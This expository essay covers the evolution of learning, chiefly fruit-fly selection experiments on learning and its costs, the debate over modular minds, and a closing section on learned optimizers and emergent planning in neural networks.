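Learning helped most when conditions changed at an intermediate rate, with periods of about 20 hours, and the difference in food was very large. It helps little when conditions change slowly, because reserves have time to adjust. When conditions change very quickly, the current ones are of little use for predicting the next few hours.

Reserves also protected the animal against mistaken expectations about the rate of change. When the environment changed faster or slower than the animal had adapted to, an animal that knew current conditions perfectly could do worse than one that used its reserves. The best action also depends on future conditions, and the informed animal was wrong about how long current conditions would last.

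Nobody has shown that real animals use their reserves in this way. Higginson and colleagues suggest testing this by manipulating hormones that help regulate feeding, such as ghrelin and leptin, so that an animal's sense of its reserves no longer matches its recent success at finding food. The animal in the model also faces only one problem, how hard to forage, for which reserves are an unusually good cue. They would be much less useful for learning which of two fruits is bitter.

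### Breeding flies that learn

Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki gave fruit flies that problem. *Experimental Evolutionary Biology of Learning in Drosophila melanogaster* (Mery, 2003) describes how they offered eight populations a choice of orange or pineapple jelly to lay eggs on. For the first three hours, one jelly contained quinine, which tastes bitter but has no smell. The researchers then replaced both with clean jelly and bred the next generation only from eggs that flies laid between three and six hours later on the flavor that had not been bitter. The bitter flavor alternated every generation, so a fixed preference was no use. Eight control populations never encountered quinine.

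Within about 20 generations, the selected flies avoided the flavor that had been bitter, while the control flies showed no response to the same training. The control flies could learn, but they needed three to five 45-minute sessions with the bitter jelly to change their preference, whereas the selected flies needed only one. After seven sessions the two groups performed equally well. The selected flies also remembered for at least three hours, while the controls' preference had disappeared after two. Mery estimates that under these conditions, better learning gave the selected flies an advantage of about 15 percent per generation by generation 23, far more than the gaps in the mate-choice model.

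This experiment shows that learning can evolve quickly when it is useful, but it used only one pattern of change. In *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory*, Dunlap-Lehtilä (2009) tested the model more directly by varying both *f* and *q* over 30 generations of flies. Whether learning evolved depended on the combination of the two. As the model predicts, learning evolved where experience was a more reliable guide than a fixed preference.

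In Mery's experiments, learning ability also evolved in populations where the same flavor was always the right choice. This seems to contradict the model, but the inequality assumes that a fixed preference for the right action already exists. These flies started with only a weak one, laying about 57 percent of their eggs on orange without training. Learning can help such flies until a strong innate preference evolves.

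Learning can in turn change how fast the innate preference evolves. When orange was always right, flies with an opportunity to learn evolved a weaker innate preference for it than flies without that opportunity. When pineapple was always right, the flies that had an opportunity to learn evolved a stronger innate preference for pineapple. Kawecki hypothesizes that experience most affects flies with no strong preference. Among flies that already lean the right way, learning would then help those with weaker preferences catch up, which would weaken selection on the innate preference. Among flies that lean the wrong way, learning would most help those with the weakest preferences, which would strengthen selection. Other explanations are possible.

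### What learning costs

Flies can evolve to learn better in 20 generations. Kawecki suggests that they had not already done so in the wild because the drawbacks of better learning outweigh its benefits. To measure one such drawback, Mery put ten eggs from either a population selected for learning or a control population in a vial with ten eggs from a white-eyed strain. When food was plentiful, selected and control flies did equally well. When it was scarce, control flies made up about 80 percent of the survivors in their vials, and selected flies about 55 percent in theirs.

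The difference remained when Mery crossed the selected populations with each other, so inbreeding does not explain it. The selected larvae had this disadvantage before they had learned anything about where to lay eggs, so it comes with the ability to learn rather than with its use.

The disadvantage of better learning when food is short is large compared with its benefit. For each white-eyed competitor that survived, 4 control flies survived (80/20), compared with about 1.2 selected flies (55/45), a ratio of more than three to one. If that ratio also held when control and selected flies competed directly, and learning gave a 15 percent advantage in every generation, severe food shortage in more than about one generation in eight would cancel the advantage. This rough calculation shows how flies could have the genes for better learning without selection making them common.

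Selected females also had lifespans 15 percent shorter than those of controls, and selected males 10 percent shorter, although Kawecki doubts that this matters much in nature, where few flies reach old age. Conversely, populations that had evolved slower aging learned poorly, as did populations that had adapted to poor food as larvae. Learning showed no such trade-off with resistance to parasitic wasps.

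Using the ability to learn can also reduce fertility. Mery trained flies repeatedly over several days to avoid first one flavor and then the other. In the selected populations, trained flies laid fewer eggs than untrained ones, but training did not reduce egg-laying in the control populations. An environment that changes too often within a lifetime could therefore select against learning, even if each lesson is useful.

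### Specialized modules or general mechanisms

The flies evolved to learn about orange and pineapple, but they also learned better with apple and tomato, and in a very different task where they had to associate an odor with violent shaking. Kawecki concludes that selection acted on a fairly general ability to learn from unpleasant experiences.

Evolutionary psychologists have debated a similar question about people. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby argue that selection produced many specialized mechanisms, often called modules, because our ancestors faced many distinct problems. They think general mechanisms are too weak to solve most of these problems unaided. One reason to agree is that the number of possible plans grows quickly with the number of choices. A sequence of 20 yes-or-no choices has about a million versions, too many to try one by one. A mechanism that already contains information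 about the problem can ignore most of them.

Cosmides and Tooby's best-known evidence comes from the Wason selection task, in which people choose which of four cards to turn over to check a rule of the form "if P, then Q." The correct cards are P and not-Q, because only these can reveal a violation, but most people choose P and Q. They do much better when the rule is a social one, such as an age limit on drinking, and the task is to find people who break it. Cosmides and Tooby see this as evidence of a mechanism for detecting cheats.

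*What can evolutionary psychology tell us about cognitive architecture?* (Dickins, 2003) reports the philosopher Jerry Fodor's objection that a difference in logic alone might explain why social rules are easier to reason about than abstract ones. An abstract rule makes a claim that could be false, while a social rule states what certain people must do. Fodor accepts modules for perception but thinks higher thought cannot consist of them, because people can draw on anything they know when they reason, as in analogies.

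Dickins adds that the result would not settle the matter even if the two versions were logically equivalent, because different mechanisms can produce the same policy. Dickins accepts that if the mind is modular, selection made it so, but denies that selection had to produce a modular mind.

The disagreement is narrower than it first appears. Dickins notes that no one in this literature explicitly argues that the mind consists entirely of modules, and Tooby and Cosmides allow for some more general mechanisms. Animals can also have different procedures for different tasks. Fawcett and colleagues give the example of noisy miners, Australian birds that use movement rules to search for hidden insects, which move around, but rely on spatial memory to find nectar, since flowers stay in place.

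Selection can also specialize a general mechanism without replacing it. Rats easily learn to associate illness with a taste but not with a light or sound, which makes sense because food is more likely to cause illness. According to *Evolution of diverse (and advanced) cognitive abilities through adaptive fine-tuning of learning*, many differences in what animals learn, how fast they learn it and how long they remember it could come from different settings of the same associative mechanism.

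Dunlap-Lehtilä produced this kind of specialization in flies by varying how reliable smells and colors were as guides over 40 generations. Flies learned better about the cue that had been reliable in their population than about the other. Selection for one task can improve learning in others, as it did in Mery and Kawecki's flies, but it can also favor learning about one kind of cue. Together, these results count against the idea that selection must produce either separate modules or a single all-purpose learner, though they don't show how specialized human reasoning is.

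### Learned optimizers in neural networks

Hubinger and colleagues asked a similar question about trained neural networks in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). Training adjusts a network to perform well, much as natural selection shapes animals. The trained network could be a set of heuristics or a "mesa-optimizer," a network that itself searches for actions that best meet some objective.

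Their argument for when a mesa-optimizer is likely resembles the one about many tasks. Suppose that training can supply a limited amount of improvement, *N*. It puts *x* into a general search procedure, which then contributes *g*(*x*) to performance on every kind of task, and divides the rest among heuristics for *P* kinds of task. Performance on each kind is

*g*(*x*) + (*N* − *x*)/*P*.

As *P* grows, the heuristics contribute less to each task, and improving the search procedure helps more than improving the heuristics. Hubinger and colleagues also expect a preference for simple programs to favor search, because a short search procedure can produce many different behaviors. A penalty on running time should favor heuristics.

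In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush and colleagues found planning in a network that had learned the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban from rewards alone. They could read planned routes from the network's internal activity, and they changed its behavior by altering that activity. The planning emerged during training along with an ability to benefit from extra computing time.

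The Sokoban experiment is good evidence that training can produce internal optimization without anyone building it in. Sokoban's many different levels fit Hubinger and colleagues' argument, but the experiment did not test which conditions matter. The network's plans consisted of moves on a Sokoban board, so it had learned to optimize within one kind of task, which is much narrower than a general ability to optimize.
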